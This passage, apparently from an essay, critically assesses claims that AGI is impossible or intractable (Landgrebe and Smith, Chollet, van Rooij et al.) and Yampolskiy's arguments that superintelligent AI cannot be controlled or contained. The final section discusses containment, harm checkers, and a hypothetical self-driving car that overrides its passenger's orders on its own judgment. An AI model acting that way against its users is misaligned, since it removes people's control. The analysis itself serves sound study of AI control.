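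It is hard to say what would refute either man's claim, because developers have changed language models a great deal by training them through trial and error and connecting them to other software. A sceptic can credit any success to these additions, while an enthusiast credits the language model. Anyone who says that language models will never do something should therefore say in advance which additions would make a system no longer count as a language model.

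### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a much stronger claim in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They say that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
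2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind and brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts their behaviour.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts their behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine that is as intelligent as a person.

The behaviour of a complex system, in their sense, depends on more than its last one or two steps, and averaging it over time and space loses information. They regard turbulence in a fluid as one of the simplest examples.

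Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, responds to every premise. He points out that a model of the brain's functions need not be a model of the brain, so the first premise allows something other than a brain to perform them. He accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system, but notes that the specialists on complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite call such systems algorithmic and deny that they are incomprehensible.

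Rapaport rejects the premise that emulation is the only way to build artificial intelligence. Emulating a system means copying how it works inside, while simulating it means only producing the same results. For example, two programs can sort a list by different steps and produce the same list. Rapaport thinks that most AI researchers want only the results, and he quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He also thinks that a machine need not resemble any particular person more closely than people resemble one another.

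Most of his criticism concerns the word "impossible" in the fourth premise. He distinguishes two claims:

- Nobody now knows a mathematical method that can model complex systems.
- There cannot be such a method.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible in principle, but according to Rapaport their evidence supports only the claim that it is impossible at present. They write repeatedly of "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model. They give the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but offer no comparable proof about complex systems.

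Landgrebe and Smith anticipated the objection that a suitable new mathematics might be found. They wrote that it would have to go further than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that everyone who has tried to model complex systems and concluded that it can't be done would have to be wrong. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg in support. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that people could have said the same about calculus before it was invented. The example of calculus shows that such a revolution is possible, though it doesn't show that another is coming. But Landgrebe and Smith need to rule one out, and they can't do that by citing the opinion of two physicists.

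Rapaport also asks why a machine would need perfect predictions. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have that reliability either. Rapaport would consider a self-driving car good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, even if it still had some.

Landgrebe and Smith argue against approximate models on the grounds that their results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport treats this as a claim about how long a calculation takes, but it reads more naturally as a claim about how errors grow, as they do in weather forecasts. Suppose a driver's error about the positions of other cars doubles every second. After ten seconds with her eyes shut, the error will be about a thousand times as large. If she looks at the road every second, it will never more than double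 before she corrects it. Exponentially growing errors prevent long-range prediction, but people and machines can often act well without predicting far ahead.

They concluded from their theory that it was impossible even to begin to collect the data for training a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport remarks that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, although he agrees with them that it does not understand what it says. If he is right about the responses, their argument ruled out something that soon existed, so at least one premise is false or the conclusion does not follow.

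The comparison with perpetual motion fails more simply because human brains exist, whereas nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine. No law of nature therefore forbids human-level intelligence as such. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that brains are not machines, but their argument then depends entirely on the premise that a machine could reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain. Rapaport finds this premise the easiest to doubt. He compares them to someone who argues that we can't reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough, though he adds that we may still need a ladder to climb into the rocket.

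None of this proves that AGI is possible. Rapaport observes that nobody has shown the missing abilities to be uncomputable, and he offers this as a reason to continue the research. It would be an argument from ignorance if it were meant as proof.

### The standard in computer science

In 2017 Chollet published the essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, an AI system improves itself, uses its greater ability to improve itself further, and soon far surpasses people. The essay annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in *Quickies* that his field has a standard for showing that something is impossible, and that Chollet "doesn't even reach the same galaxy as that standard".

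Aaronson does not spell out the standard, but computer scientists who call a problem unsolvable normally define it exactly, specify a kind of machine, and prove that no such machine can solve it. If they can't prove that, they may prove that a fast solution would also give a fast solution to other problems that most experts consider intractable.

Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem. As Aaronson summarises it, no method beats brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. If someone hides a key in one of a thousand boxes at random, every order of opening them is equally good. But people don't leave their keys at random, so looking by the front door first works better than starting in the attic. The theorem is true, but it doesn't apply to a clever machine unless the problems the machine would face are random too.

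Chollet's other arguments, in Aaronson's summary, are that most intelligence resides in culture rather than in individuals, that extremely intelligent people do not achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and that humans don't recursively improve themselves, so no machine could. Aaronson offers von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples to the second. The third is a generalization from one kind of mind to every possible kind, although a program, unlike a brain, can copy and edit itself. Aaronson finds valuable criticisms in the essay but objects to its certainty, as he does to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near certainty of the opposite.

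### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij and five colleagues tried to meet the standard. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they accept that human thinking may be a kind of computation, and argue that nobody can feasibly produce a human-like system by training it on data. They imagine an engineer who can sample as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation and what a person might do in it. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person, and it only has to do so noticeably more often than a program that guesses. Their proof goes roughly like this:

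1. Some collections of questions and answers follow a rule that a short program can express. For others, no short program does noticeably better than guessing.
2. Telling these two kinds of collection apart is an NP-hard problem. Finding the shortest route through many cities is another. For such problems nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and a fast method for one would give fast methods for a huge class of others.
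3. If the engineer had a fast method of learning human behaviour from examples, she could apply it to any such collection. If the resulting program did better than guessing, the collection would follow a rule.
4. So a fast method of learning human behaviour would solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

Michael Guerzhoy objected to the third step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof assumes without justification that it would also work on arbitrary collections of questions and answers. Human behaviour may have regularities that make it much easier to learn than the hardest of those collections.

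If the step were allowed, it would also rule out programs that already exist, because it doesn't depend on the behaviour being human. With pictures of handwritten numerals as the examples, it would imply that no program can feasibly learn to read them, but banks have used such programs since the 1990s. Rapaport makes a related point about Landgrebe and Smith, that people can solve some versions of the route problem even if no fast method solves them all.

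Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. It would also have to allow for the fact that every learning system favours some patterns over others, and that this bias may suit human behaviour. A defender of van Rooij and colleagues can correctly reply that nobody has proved human behaviour easy to learn, but the theorem still leaves open whether it is hard.

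Even a repaired proof would apply only to systems that learn from examples of behaviour, not to a system that people built by understanding how thinking works. "Intractable" also means only that the computation needed grows too fast for large enough problems, not that they are impossible to solve in principle.

### Whether anyone could control a far more capable system

People who worry about AI also make impossibility claims. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, criticise those who dismiss the dangers by calling some advance impossible. They use a parallel-case argument, replying that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago. But Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also holds that nobody will ever be able to guarantee control of a system far more capable than people. A critic could give him the same reply,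 that many things have seemed impossible before. That reply would be inadequate, because some of his arguments are from principle.

One argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is a paradox. Suppose that a system obeys every order and someone orders it to disobey. If it obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. So no system can obey every possible order. The reasoning is valid, but it applies to soldiers and trained dogs as well as to AI. A builder can avoid the paradox by not requiring the system to obey such orders.

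A more serious argument uses the halting problem. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) gives a version of it. Suppose a program could tell, for any other program, whether running it would ever cause harm. If a program that is harmless while it runs is changed to do something harmful as soon as it finishes, the new program causes harm if and only if the original stops. The harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker can exist.

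This proves that no checker works for every program, but a builder only needs one that works for the program she wants to run, and she can refuse to run anything she can't check. Yampolskiy can answer that a system far more capable than people would be too complicated to check. That may well be true of anything like today's neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. But it doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't show that capable systems have to be built that way.

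He also argues that people cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, because if they could, they would be as intelligent as the system. But control doesn't require exact prediction. A beginner can't predict a chess program's moves but can be sure they will be legal if the software rejects illegal ones. Preventing harm this way is harder, because nobody has defined harm as exactly as the rules of chess define a legal move.

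Yampolskiy's argument about the meaning of control is harder to dismiss. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might stop at once, even in the middle of a motorway. It might wait for a safe place, or guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to the next one. Or it might take the passenger to a gym without being told to, because exercise would do him good. The more the car relies on its own judgment, the safer he may be and the less he controls it. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both complete safety and complete control.

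That seems right if "complete" means that the car obeys foolish orders and never lets anyone come to harm. But the argument doesn't rule out a tolerable compromise, such as a car that won't stop on a motorway but otherwise goes where its passengers want. As with Landgrebe and Smith, much depends on whether anyone needs perfection. Yampolskiy has a better reason to demand it, since a single failure by a very powerful system might be irreversible. If the chance of such a failure is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 37 per cent. If it is 0.01 per cent a year, the chance is 99 per cent. His arguments from principle show that the risk can't be zero, but not whether it is nearer 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year.

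The rest of his case is an argument from absence. Nobody has found a method that guarantees control of such a system, or proved that one exists. This is true, but search coverage so far is low. Few people worked on the problem until recently, and none of them has had a system far more capable than people to test a method on. These failures should hardly change anyone's view of whether control is impossible in principle, by the calculation Davidson applied to AGI.

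Yampolskiy thinks developers should have to prove they can control such a system before they build it. This demand does not depend on his claim that control is impossible. A system built next year will be uncontrolled if nobody knows how to control it by then, even if someone could have found a method in 2060.
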